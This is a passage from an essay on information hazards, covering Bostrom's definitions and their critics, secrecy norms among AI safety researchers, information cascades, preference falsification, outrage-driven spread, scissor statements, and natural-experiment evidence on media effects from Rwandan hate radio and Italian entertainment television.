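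The phone records are the hardest case for Bostrom's broad definition. They hurt the murderer by showing the police where he was, which he already knew, and society gains when the police find out. People ordinarily call such information a "secret". Bostrom can handle the case by specifying whose point of view he means, but people who use the term "information hazard" in conversation rarely do so.

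The newer terms also have weaknesses. "Cognitohazard" suggests something that damages a person's thinking, but the term also covers spoilers, which only reduce enjoyment. The definition of an exfohazard refers to many people having the information, but one person with the smallpox genome and a good laboratory could be enough to cause harm. Wider access matters in that case mainly because it raises the chance that an attacker has the genome.

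"Exfohazard" is still useful for thinking about a whole society. It fits the accurate report on corruption, for example, which can help each reader but makes everyone worse off if all of them act on it. It fits Bostrom's comparison of television with opiates less well. Any damage would affect viewers first and reach society through them, so television would harm both individuals and society.

### Can almost any fact qualify?

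Bostrom imagines a dying woman whose only son has just died in a distant war. If the letter reaches her before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair, and that is enough to make the news a hazard for her. It may still be better for her to know. She might want to change her will, and some moral theories hold that a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of what matters most to her.

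By Bostrom's definition, nearly every fact is a hazard to somebody. For example, a good review of one restaurant takes customers from the restaurant next door. The breadth is defensible in a catalogue meant to draw attention to harms that people overlook.

The breadth of the definition causes trouble when people use the term to decide what others may know. Many listeners take "information hazard" to mean information that everyone should want to suppress, but the definition requires only that the information might harm someone. A speaker can use the stronger meaning to win an argument and switch to the weaker one when challenged.

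Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* (2020) says that people often use the term without defining it, and that many have not read Bostrom's 34-page paper. Language model researchers add to the confusion by also using the term for leaks of private or sensitive information. Calling an article an information hazard therefore tells an editor little. She needs to know whom it could hurt, how badly, how likely that is, and what readers would lose if she left it out.

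### Whose interests does the label serve?

Nadezhda Alliluyeva, Joseph Stalin's second wife, died in 1932 after a quarrel with him, apparently by suicide. Soviet officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and the state later executed both after a trial allegedly about something else. Bostrom uses the case to illustrate the danger of knowing too much. But the doctors' knowledge endangered them only because Stalin wanted to hide the truth, and calling that truth a hazard draws attention away from him.

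Some critics think "information hazard" is mostly a name for conflicts of interest, and much of Bostrom's paper fits their view. On a sceptical count of 33 hazards he defines, 12 come with plainly adversarial examples, such as blackmail or one company copying another. Nine more may involve an adversary or a clash of interests. The other 12, which include spoilers and copycat suicides, do not require a conflict. The count depends on how one reads the examples, however. The used-car market counts as adversarial here, even though buyers and owners of good cars both lose when they cannot trade.

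The critics have a better argument from decision theory, where a standard result is that free information can never lower a rational person's expected payoff. Suppose there is an even chance of rain. A walker who carries an umbrella gets a payoff of 6 in any weather. Without it she gets 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an average of 5, so she takes the umbrella. With a perfect forecast she can leave it at home on dry days, and her average rises to 8. If the forecast is worthless, she can ignore it and still get 6.

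In symbols, *w* is the state of the world, *a* is her action, *u* is her payoff and *o* is what she observes. *P(o)* is the probability of that observation, and *E* is an average weighted by probability:

Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[u(w, a) | o] ≥ maxₐ E[u(w, a)]

She can choose a different action for each observation on the left side, but must choose one action for all of them on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because she can still choose the same action every time. A true fact can mislead her on a particular day, as when dark clouds pass without rain, but she cannot expect to lose by learning it.

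When someone withholds information from others for their own good, it makes sense to ask who else benefits. For example, a company might forbid its engineers to read a privacy law and have its lawyers write simpler guidelines for them. This could spare the engineers some confusion, but it would also help the company deny that it had knowingly broken the law. It is also suspicious if the people withholding the information chose to learn it themselves and do not regret it.

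But the result assumes that a person reasons well, has enough self-control to act on her conclusions, and does not mind the knowledge itself. A spoiler violates the last assumption, and a recovering alcoholic who reads about fine wine may violate the second. The result also applies only to a person deciding alone. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot contact each other. They know of only one café, so both go there. If each then sees an advertisement for another café that is just as good, they may go to different places and both be worse off, even though the advertisement is accurate and they want the same thing.

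The café example works only if the two cafés are about equally good, since otherwise both friends would choose the better one. Even so, it shows that true information can disrupt coordination without any conflict. Norm hazards work similarly, because honest behaviour also depends on what people expect of each other. The critics' argument is therefore a good reason to distrust individuals who keep secrets for other people's benefit, but a weaker reason to dismiss hazards to a whole society.

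Another fear is that the vocabulary makes cover-ups look respectable. Church officials who know that a priest abused children could call this fact an information hazard because it would distress the congregation and shake its faith. Bostrom's definition covers distress, so they would be using the term correctly, but listeners might think the officials had an impartial reason for silence. Churches hid abuse long before the term existed, and any phrase meaning "harmful to the community" would serve the same purpose, but a technical term may make the excuse sound more expert. Requiring anyone who uses the term to say who would be harmed, and how, would make the officials' excuse much harder to defend.

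### Secrecy among AI safety researchers

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes how such norms worked among people trying to make AI safe. He writes that he at first accepted the case for keeping dangerous ideas secret, but turned against it after seeing the results.

Beren argues that secrecy prevents people from finding out whether an idea is any good. If someone thinks of a way to make AI more powerful but decides it is too dangerous to share, colleagues cannot point out a flaw or say that others have already tried it. The person also has little reason to search the literature, because they do not intend to pursue the idea. Beren says he has often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous when it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Even an idea that seems to be missing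 from the literature may have been tried without success, since researchers rarely publish failures.

Status makes the problem worse. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems clever and responsible, and loses nothing if the idea is worthless, because nobody else sees it. Beren compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced share. In organisations, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and senior staff usually decide what counts as dangerous. A cynical leader can claim to have secret reasons for a bad decision, keep employees from sharing what they know about misconduct, or threaten whistleblowers.

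This is one man's account of one community, and he does not say how many false alarms he saw or how many secrets were worth keeping. But the mechanism is plausible, and people have described something similar in other fields. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that in national security "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status" and that many insiders draw their power from classified information. In biosecurity, even senior professionals disagree about what to withhold, which makes it hard for newcomers to learn the rules.

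Beren also argues that secrecy rests on a mistaken view of how science advances. He thinks most progress comes from many people building on each other's work, so a small circle of trusted insiders is unlikely to solve AI safety. If later advances in machine learning had been shared only with the experts of 2012, he writes, most of the people who have since contributed to the field could never have entered it. Researchers who make AI more powerful already share their work freely, and he fears that safety researchers will fall behind if they don't do the same.

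Defenders of secrecy reply that fields differ in how soon someone else would find the same idea. Several groups were close to inventing the transistor, and its inventors at Bell Labs worried that a rival would get there first. Claude Shannon's theory of information, also from Bell Labs, seems to have surprised almost everyone. Secrecy would achieve little for an idea like the transistor, but it could delay one like Shannon's for years. It is often hard to know in advance which kind of idea one has.

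Beren does accept that some information should stay secret, such as a new technique that made AI training a hundred times faster. He would allow people to call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

- It advances AI capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- Researchers in the field do not already know about it.
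- It has no use for safety.

This test would have screened out the old ideas that he complains about. But to show that a technique works at scale, someone has to build it, and the people who build it may leak it. The test would suit biology even less, because researchers would have to make an altered virus and prove that it spreads more easily before keeping quiet about it.

### Alternatives to secrecy

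The usual objection to the concept is that it invites censorship. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and he also lists several responses that don't involve suppression. Society can tolerate some risks and insure against others. It can also spend less on finding certain things out, just as a filmgoer who wants to be surprised avoids reviews.

Other responses, such as giving Bob the fuller information that might save him, deal with the harm directly. Universal public health care would solve the insurance problem that genetic tests create, because premiums would no longer depend on who knew the results. For distraction and some biases, Bostrom suggests changing the format or context in which information appears. The guidelines on reporting suicide work in roughly this way, although they also recommend leaving out the method.

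Bostrom is also wary of suppression for practical reasons. An enemy who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, and a ban can attract readers, as it did for *Spycatcher*. He adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Kantrowitz went further, arguing that a country which adopted openness in peacetime would become militarily stronger, even if its rivals kept their secrets.

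None of this means secrecy is always wrong. Openness is safest when an attacker also needs something that governments can control, which, as Kurzweil and Joy complained, is not true of a virus. EA Forum's *Information hazard* explains that the right policy depends partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself and whether restricting people's liberty is wrong. It also depends on the factual question of what suppression would achieve. Two people who agree that a genome is dangerous can still disagree about publishing it if one of them thinks the secret would leak within a year.

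Bostrom ends his paper by describing two opposing attitudes, and he does not choose between them. One is to stop treating the pursuit of truth as an unconditional good and to decide which fields society should promote, leave alone or obstruct. Scholars tend to favour their own fields, so outsiders would have to take part in these decisions. But someone would have to select the outsiders, and they might have interests of their own. The other is to accept that some truths do harm but still defend free inquiry, on the grounds that attempts to control it are more dangerous.

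Bostrom thinks that perhaps the strongest argument for almost unlimited free speech is itself based on an information hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are valuable but fragile, and they could erode if people allowed themselves convenient exceptions. This would be a norm hazard, so a person can support free speech because they take information hazards seriously. The argument depends on how fragile the norms are, and Bostrom offers no evidence on this. The long-accepted exceptions for jurors and patients have done no obvious damage to the general respect for truth. But those exceptions are narrow, and because they are public, people can challenge them, which they can't do when a researcher privately decides that an idea is too dangerous to discuss.

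## How could ideas or media weaken a whole society?

A society can become worse at reasoning even if none of its members becomes less intelligent. People may copy each other and disregard what they know, or give up honest habits because they expect others to do the same. The ideas that spread fastest may be inaccurate, and quarrels may distract people from a real danger. Simple models of several of these mechanisms show what can happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it happens.

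### How a crowd takes the wrong road

Bostrom illustrates information cascades with hundreds of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival. Vandals have damaged the signs at a junction, and each driver has only a dim memory of the previous year, which gives her a 2/3 chance of choosing the right road.

In thick fog the drivers cannot see each other, so each follows her own memory and about two thirds arrive. That is enough for the festival to start, and the lost drivers can then find it by the music.

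As a group, the fans know more than any one of them. If 11 of them stopped and voted, the majority would be right about 88% of the time. This is the chance that at least 6 of the 11 remember correctly:

Σₖ C(11, k) · (2/3)ᵏ · (1/3)¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.88, for k from 6 to 11

*C(11, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* drivers out of 11. With 101 voters, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. This works only if the drivers make their mistakes independently.

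In clear weather, each driver can see which way the cars ahead turned, but not what their drivers remembered. The first driver follows her own memory. If the second driver remembers the opposite direction, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he trusts himself. But if the first two cars both turn right, the third driver should turn right even if she remembers left, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth driver knows that the third would have turned right whatever she remembered, so he learns nothing from her choice and copies the first two, as does everyone behind him.

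The first two drivers are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both right with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they turn different ways, their hints cancel out, and the next two drivers start afresh. If *w* is the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong road, then:

w = 1/9 + (4/9)w, so w = 1/5

Bostrom puts the chance at 1/9, but that is only the chance that the first two drivers both err. It leaves out cases where the first two disagree and the crowd still goes wrong later.

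Copying makes sense for each driver, because someone far back in the queue is right 80% of the time if she follows the cars ahead, compared with 67% if she relies on her memory. But the crowd wastes nearly everything its members know, since on average fewer than four drivers use their own memories before the copying begins, however long the queue is. One time in five, the whole crowd gets lost and there is no festival, which would almost never happen in fog. A driver who ignored the traffic would be more likely to get lost, but she would give the people behind her new evidence.

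The problem arises when people see others' choices but not their reasons. If the drivers could compare memories, clear weather would help them. Bestseller lists and article share counts have the same defect, because they don't show how many people checked what they were passing on. Bostrom notes that researchers have used cascades to explain fads in finance, politics and medical practice. He adds that cascades may inflate the fame of eminent scientists, because people unsure who did the work tend to credit the better-known name.

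These cascades are also easy to break. The whole queue relies on a lead of two hints, so the odds that it is on the right road are only 4 to 1. A driver whose map is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so she should leave the queue if her map shows a different road. Drivers who know about her map should follow her. Copying does lasting damage mainly when nobody has better evidence, or when people cannot tell who has it.

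### When honesty stops paying

Drivers' beliefs don't affect where the road to Glastonbury runs, but a change in beliefs can change the facts when people's best choices depend on what others do. Economists call a situation an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and a society can have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose half of a country's traders pay bribes whatever anyone else does. The other half will pay only if they believe more than 40% of traders do, and they think the figure is about 10%. A newspaper then correctly reports that it is 50%. The honest traders now expect to lose contracts to their rivals, so they start paying too, and the figure rises to 100%. If only 30% had been paying, an accurate report would have changed nobody's behaviour, but a false report of 50% would still have led the honest traders to start paying.

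In real life, people have different tipping points. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), a blog post about explanations of the Arab Spring uprisings, traces this idea to the social scientists Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling. In their models, each person makes a choice only after a certain number of others have made it.

In a group of ten officials, one might take bribes whatever the others do, another only if one colleague does, a third only if two do, and so on up to an official who needs nine. All ten would end up taking bribes. But if the second official needed two corrupt colleagues instead of one, only the first would take bribes. Outsiders can't see these thresholds, so an editor can hardly predict whether a report on corruption will lead more officials to take bribes.

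A bad equilibrium can last a long time. Every trader might prefer a country without bribes, but a trader who stops paying them while others continue loses business. Bostrom suggests that some socially conservative views may rest on a fear of sliding into such an equilibrium. People with these views may defend even a rule that does little good by itself, because breaking it could weaken respect for other rules.

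But people can use this reasoning to defend almost any custom, including a corrupt one. Secrecy also costs taxpayers money, because they keep paying for crooked contracts. And a report can make a society more honest. If the newspaper published its figure together with news of a hundred arrests, traders might expect bribery to decline and decide that it was no longer worth the risk.

### Secrets that everyone knows

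Expectations can also keep a government in power when most people dislike it. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people hide their wish for change as long as the opposition seems weak. He calls this preference falsification. It makes the opposition look weaker than it is, which gives people a reason to keep hiding their views. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead a few people to speak out. Their example encourages people who are more cautious to do the same, and support for the government may collapse.

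The way people learn something can matter as much as what they learn. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, of whom 800 dislike the government, and each of the 800 would join a protest if she were sure that 100 others would come. If every resident reads about the 800 in a secret leaflet, she doesn't know whether her neighbours have read it too or expect anyone to act on it. If a radio station that the whole town listens to announces the same figure, everybody knows that everybody has heard it. The figure is then common knowledge, and joining a protest is much less frightening.

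Kuran applied his theory to the revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never*. He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of communist rule, "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. The paper also describes how people who joined the opposition late claimed to be long-standing opponents, which encouraged more people to switch sides. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that Lenin told an audience weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917 that he would never live to see it.

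The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Hidden preferences are hard to measure, so an observer could describe almost any quiet dictatorship as ready to fall. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model can explain why political cascades are possible but rare. Simulations can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether it explains what happened in 1989.

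The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev is the best-known example of a government that released damaging truths. His policy of *glasnost*, or openness, relaxed censorship in the second half of the 1980s, and newspapers began to write frankly about Stalin's terror. In December 1989 the Soviet parliament condemned the secret agreement of 1939 in which Stalin and Hitler had divided up eastern Europe. Many people in the Baltic states already knew about it. But the official admission made it much harder for anyone to pretend that their countries had joined the Soviet Union freely, and the union broke up two years later.

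This sequence fits Kuran's account, but the Soviet state also had a failing economy and strong nationalist movements, and Gorbachev was reluctant to use force on a large scale. Nobody can say with confidence how much openness contributed.

Soviet leaders could fairly have called glasnost an information hazard for themselves, but that doesn't mean it harmed Soviet society's ability to reason. Citizens learned more about their own history and could criticise bad policies in public. Preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their real views under social pressure, damages collective reasoning long before any revolution, because rulers who frighten people into praising them have trouble finding out what is going wrong. The Soviet collapse did bring great suffering, and Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. But that is a loss of welfare, and a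 population can become poorer and sicker while its beliefs become more accurate.

The pretence can also protect people. Suppose many residents of a town dislike a minority but keep quiet because they think their neighbours would disapprove. Publishing an accurate poll that shows the dislike is common could make open hostility respectable, which would leave the minority worse off.

### Ideas that spread because they make people angry

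In each of these cases, people respond sensibly to what they learn about each other. Another mechanism affects which ideas they encounter. As with Convergence Analysis's memetic downside risks, the versions of an idea that people pass on most readily aren't necessarily the most accurate.

An exaggerated story can reach far more people than an accurate one even if readers are only slightly more likely to share it. Suppose 1,000 people read an accurate version of a story and another 1,000 read an exaggerated one. Each reader of the accurate version passes it to 0.9 new people on average, and each reader of the exaggerated version to 1.1. After 20 rounds, the accurate version is reaching about 120 new readers per round and the exaggerated one about 6,700. This can happen even if no reader prefers falsehood, as long as readers are slightly more inclined to share something that surprises or annoys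 them.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described one form of this selection in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). The animal rights group PETA offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat, which infuriated commentators. Another charity, Vegan Outreach, campaigns for animals much more responsibly, but Alexander thinks hardly anyone has heard of it. He argues that most people who learn about factory farming already dislike it, so activists need attention more than they need agreement. They can get attention by being outrageous, but this also turns some people against the cause.

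Alexander adds that people prove their loyalty to a group better by supporting a doubtful claim than by supporting a well-proven one. Anybody would believe an accusation backed by video, so believing it doesn't show loyalty. Members of a movement therefore have a reason to argue about its weakest cases.

Alexander offers two deaths from 2014 as evidence. Eric Garner died after police in New York choked him, and a month later an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown. Among white Americans who expressed an opinion, 63% sided with Garner, while 73% sided with the officer who shot Brown. Brown's death, the more divisive case, dominated the news for months, and Garner's attracted wide attention only later. During the controversy, the share of white people confident that their local police treated black and white people equally rose from 35% to 52%, which Alexander interprets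 as a backlash.

These figures fit his theory but don't establish it. The two cases differed in other ways, including the scale of the early protests in Ferguson, and the poll has no comparison group of people who had not followed the story. Alexander also reports that his blog posts about charity drew about 2,000 readers and his most divisive posts about 16,000, but these figures come from a single blog.

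His title refers to a parasite that passes between cats and rats. He suggests that opposing movements can sustain each other in a similar way, because each side's actions help both sides recruit. For example, a terrorist attack angers Americans, who then support bombing, and the bombing angers young Afghans, some of whom become terrorists.

Selection can also favour the truth when people suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. An investor who believes a false rumour about a company loses money and has a reason to check next time. A voter who believes a false claim about the budget hardly ever suffers for it, because one vote rarely decides an election. If this is right, politics should be more vulnerable to false beliefs than business or engineering.

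Software could speed up the selection. Political campaigns already test several versions of an advertisement and keep the most effective one. A language model could write thousands of versions and adjust them after each response, giving propagandists much faster feedback than they had in the past. Large movements might gain the most, because they have more money and more data about their audiences. Even a 10% higher rate of sharing compounds over many rounds, so none of this requires a sudden leap in persuasive power.

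### Too much to notice

People who are arguing about one story have less time for others. For example, an intelligence analyst receives 100 reports a day, 10 of which contain real warnings, and has time to read 50. If she chooses at random, she will find five of the warnings on average. If an adversary then sends her 900 truthful but irrelevant reports a day, without removing any of the originals, she will still read 50 but find an average of only one warning every two days.

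International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* applies this idea to governments, which have to look for new risks while responding to current ones. It suggests that an adversary could spread aggressive messages about a growing nuclear threat to draw attention away from something else. Seger and colleagues describe an "attention economy" in which publishers compete for attention too, and give up some accuracy to get it.

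The analyst could filter for the most reliable reports, but only if she knew which sources to trust. A flood of irrelevant reports threatens epistemic security by keeping reliable information from the people who need it, while fake experts and forged documents make that information harder to recognise.

In the same report, Seger and colleagues identify two trends that make reliable information harder to recognize. New technology makes it more difficult to judge whether a source is trustworthy, and insular communities form quickly and reject information that challenges their views. In such a society, someone with accurate information might act on it correctly but persuade nobody else to do the same.

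In *Epistemic security*, GFMD, a network of organisations that support journalism, distinguishes information integrity from epistemic security. Information integrity concerns the quality of content, while epistemic security concerns the stability of the whole system by which a society knows things. A country could therefore have excellent newspapers and still be epistemically insecure if half its people refused to believe them.

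### Statements designed to divide people

Alexander's short story *Sort By Controversial* (2018) imagines an extreme case. Programmers train a neural network on an archive of 1.7 billion online comments to predict what people will find controversial, because controversy sells. The network can also write its own statements, and the programmers test one on themselves.

In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, the narrator reads a statement about the design of his team's own software and finds it so obviously false that he thinks the program that generated it is broken. His colleague Shiri finds it obviously true and believes the company is already working that way. They ask two senior programmers, who also disagree with each other, and soon all four are fighting. Readers call such a sentence a "scissor statement". In the story, it becomes dangerous only when people discuss it.

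Such statements could exist only if people who get on well had hidden differences, so that the same words seemed obviously true to some and obviously false to others. In 2015 a photograph of a dress divided people in a similar way, with some seeing it as blue and black and others as white and gold. But hardly anyone cared about the colour of the dress, and a scissor statement would also have to concern something that people were ready to fight over.

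Talking would also have to make matters worse. Two people baffled by each other's answers can often discover by talking that they understood a word differently. To prevent this, the statement would have to make each think that the other was dishonest or wicked, so that neither looked for a misunderstanding.

Finally, somebody would have to find such statements. If a fraction *p* of a group accepts a statement, two members chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 18% when nine in ten people accept the statement, and peaks at 50% when the group is evenly split. To divide any group, a program would need to predict the opinions of people who had never discussed the subject, and would probably need a different statement for each group.

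Users of the forum MetaFilter discussed the story in a thread also called *Sort By Controversial* (2019), and some thought it got cause and effect backwards. One argued that people were already divided before the American football player Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem, and that his protest became a symbol of that division. Others complained that the story treats disagreement as a malfunction, when people may have good reasons for disagreeing about justice. These readers are probably right about most famous controversies. Scissor statements could still exist, but those controversies would not be good evidence for them.

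In 2024 a LessWrong user asked ChatGPT to write scissor statements, claims meant to divide people bitterly, and posted the results as *Real life sort by controversial*. Commenters replied that the program had only restated well-known controversies in obnoxious language. One commenter suggested that disagreement about the nature of conscious experience comes closer, since each side finds its own view obvious, but it seldom leads to extreme hostility. Models have improved so much since then that this failure is weak evidence about what they could write today.

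Earlier experiments suggest that software can learn, to some extent, which wording divides people. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), researchers trained a model to write statements that a group could accept. On questions that divided the group, about 66% of its statements were less divisive than the position statement the group had started from, compared with 53% to 59% for simpler versions of the model. Someone could in principle train a model to write divisive statements instead. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), human raters found one model's messages significantly more divisive than those of three others, but they judged how the text read, not whether it caused arguments.

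Bitter political divisions may have simpler causes. Commenters on *Scissors statements for president*, a LessWrong post from the day of the 2024 American election, blamed a voting system in which the candidate with the most votes wins. They also pointed out that each party gains by making the other's candidate look as objectionable as possible. A voter may then be unable to understand how any decent person could support that candidate, even though nobody has discovered a specially divisive statement.

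### The argument in five premises

The claim that someone could deliberately weaken a society through ideas or media depends on five premises:

1. Societies depend on collective reasoning.
2. Some content or media lower it.
3. The effect is large and lasting.
4. Someone can aim it at a society without suffering equal harm.
5. Defences do not keep pace.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only about a 33% chance. A person who fears an accidental decline can leave out the premise about aiming, which raises the figure to 41%.

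Societies need some collective reasoning, but they may need less than the argument assumes. Engineers keep the power grid running and surgeons operate successfully whatever the public believes about electricity or medicine. Voters have never known most details of policy, and some political philosophers doubt that most voters could judge economic questions well under any conditions. The assumption is most convincing when millions of people must act on the same facts at once, as in an epidemic or a bank run.

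Sceptics of the claim that media lower collective reasoning say that media may only reveal what people already thought. Viewers choose their channels, so the audience of a partisan channel might be just as partisan without it. Media can also help and harm at the same time, as the internet does by carrying rumours and letting people look up facts quickly. Researchers would need to measure both the good and bad effects to show that media lower collective reasoning overall.

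Even a real effect may be too small or too brief to weaken a society. People forget messages, and opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out. How long an effect lasts also depends on the mechanism. A cascade can end as soon as someone trustworthy produces better evidence, but a corrupt equilibrium can last for decades after everyone understands it. Lasting damage is therefore more plausible for norms and trust than for particular false beliefs.

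Ideas cross borders, so a government that spreads contempt for elections or doctors abroad may find its own citizens repeating the same slogans. It can try to protect itself by censoring them, but censorship encourages preference falsification, and its officials no longer know what people think. An attacker can reduce the risk by exploiting quarrels that matter only in the target country, such as a dispute between two of its regions. It still has to predict how people there will react, and PETA's example suggests that outrage can strengthen the other side.

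The usual objection to the last premise is that people learn. They become wary of new kinds of advertising and fraud, and the software that writes propaganda can also help detect it or draft a statement that opponents will accept. But one of the easiest defences, distrusting clever arguments, is itself harmful. People who expect such arguments to be traps may stop listening to arguments and ask only whether the speaker belongs to their side. This would protect them from manipulators, but it would also make it very hard for an honest outsider to correct them.

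## Have broadcasts and foreign influence campaigns weakened societies?

The effect of a radio station or television channel on its audience is hard to measure, because people choose what to watch or listen to. Sometimes, though, a hill blocks the signal to one village but not the next, or a network reaches one town years before its neighbour. Researchers call these cases natural experiments, because chance has divided people into groups much as a researcher would. Such cases in Rwanda, Italy and East Germany provide some of the best evidence on whether mass media can change a population.

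### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, the country's most popular radio station, broadcast calls to exterminate the Tutsi. Political allies of the extremists had set up the station the year before. Few people in the countryside could read a newspaper, so most Rwandans got their news only from the radio.

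In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the hills that blocked RTLM's radio signal in parts of Rwanda to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. He calculated which parts of 1,065 villages could receive the station, then compared villages within the same small district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence, about 510,000 nationwide.

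Rwandan villages with full reception of the radio station RTLM had 62 to 69% more prosecutions for genocide violence than villages with none. Most villages had poor reception, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participation to RTLM, or roughly 51,000 people. The share was 29% for organised militias and 6.5% for other civilians. Most of the extra militia violence occurred because reception in one village raised participation in the villages around it. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to a radio.

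RTLM falsely claimed that Hutus had to kill Tutsis in self-defence, but it also made clear that the new government would not punish the killers, which was true. Bostrom would call this second message a norm hazard, because it removed an expectation of punishment that had restrained people. Listeners' knowledge that their neighbours had heard the same thing may also have mattered. Militia violence rose sharply only where a large part of the village had reception, although the estimates behind this pattern are imprecise.

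The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. About 15% of those who answered the question said that radio had led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. The timing also casts doubt on the popular belief, because most of the killing took place in April and the most inflammatory broadcasts in the surviving transcripts date from mid-May onwards. However, the transcripts are patchy, and only four of the 34 are known to come from the worst weeks.

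Straus concludes that radio had "marginal and conditional effects". This is closer than it sounds to Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that RTLM accounted for 10% of participation, which would leave 90% to other causes. Straus also found signs that radio stirred up some hard-line local leaders, who then went from house to house recruiting others. A man they recruited could truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, so a survey of perpetrators would miss part of the station's effect.

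Straus also argues that the broadcasts mattered only because a civil war had resumed and extremists controlled the army and much of the local administration. Comparing villages cannot disprove this, because all of them were in the same war. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* made this point about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper. Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) repeated that the evidence refutes the belief in "widespread, direct effects".

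In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, doubts the 10% figure. He points out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM at home, not whether they listened. Africans in comparable regions often carried radios to the fields or gathered where reception was good. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard.

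If such habits only blurred the difference between villages, they would make RTLM's effect look smaller than it was. They could exaggerate it only if they varied systematically with the terrain, which is possible but nobody has shown. Danning's other evidence is a stronger reason for doubt. Information about radio reception did not improve the model's predictions for villages he had held back from the analysis, and another researcher who used the same data for larger districts found no significant link between reception and the level of killing. Both tests could miss a modest effect, but 10% is best treated as a rough estimate.

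RTLM helped some Rwandans act together on a false belief about their neighbours. It damaged collective reasoning by making beliefs less accurate and less likely to be corrected, not by stopping people from acting together. The first people the extremists killed included moderate Hutus who might have contradicted the station.

### Entertainment television in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi built the Italian television network Mediaset in the early 1980s by buying local stations. By 1985 about half the population could receive it with a good signal, and by 1990 nearly everyone could. About 90% of its airtime went to light entertainment and films, and it had no news programmes until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, devoted more than half of its airtime to news and education. Towns that received Mediaset early therefore had several more years of its entertainment than other towns, but no extra political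 news.

Berlusconi founded a political party, Forza Italia, a few months before the 1994 election and won. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared nearby towns where the terrain had made the early signal from his television channels stronger or weaker. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the party's 1994 vote share by 0.85 percentage points. The effect lasted for five elections, until 2008. In 2013 it faded, and the towns with the stronger signal instead gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a very different ideology. This makes it unlikely that viewers had voted for Forza Italia simply out of gratitude for Berlusconi's programmes.

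The whole effect came from two age groups. A stronger early signal raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by about 8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985, and by about 10 points among those aged 55 or over. The older viewers had become attached to Mediaset and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. Among the children, those with a stronger signal scored lower as adults, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth in literacy. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to join associations.

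These test results are the nearest thing to evidence for Bostrom's suggestion that television might affect a population as opiates do, but they are not very reliable. The survey covered 4,598 adults, most of whom were not young children in 1985, and the literacy result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Durante and colleagues also had test scores for almost 1.4 million military conscripts, who were between 7 and 12 in 1985. Among the conscripts, a stronger signal lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 7. It raised the share who scored too low to serve by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The larger sample suggests that most children lost very little, while a few who were already struggling may have lost more.

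Durante and colleagues cite a study which found that access to television slightly raised children's test scores in the United States in the 1950s. Whether television helps or harms scores may depend on what children watch and whether it replaces a more educational activity, such as reading.

Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose that Mediaset changed political attitudes through the values its programmes promoted, not by making viewers less able to think. The effect on votes could be real under either explanation, so only the test scores bear directly on whether television made people think less well. A vote for a populist party is not evidence of poor reasoning, since people can have good reasons to reject established parties, and corruption scandals had just discredited Italy's.

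### Western television in East Germany

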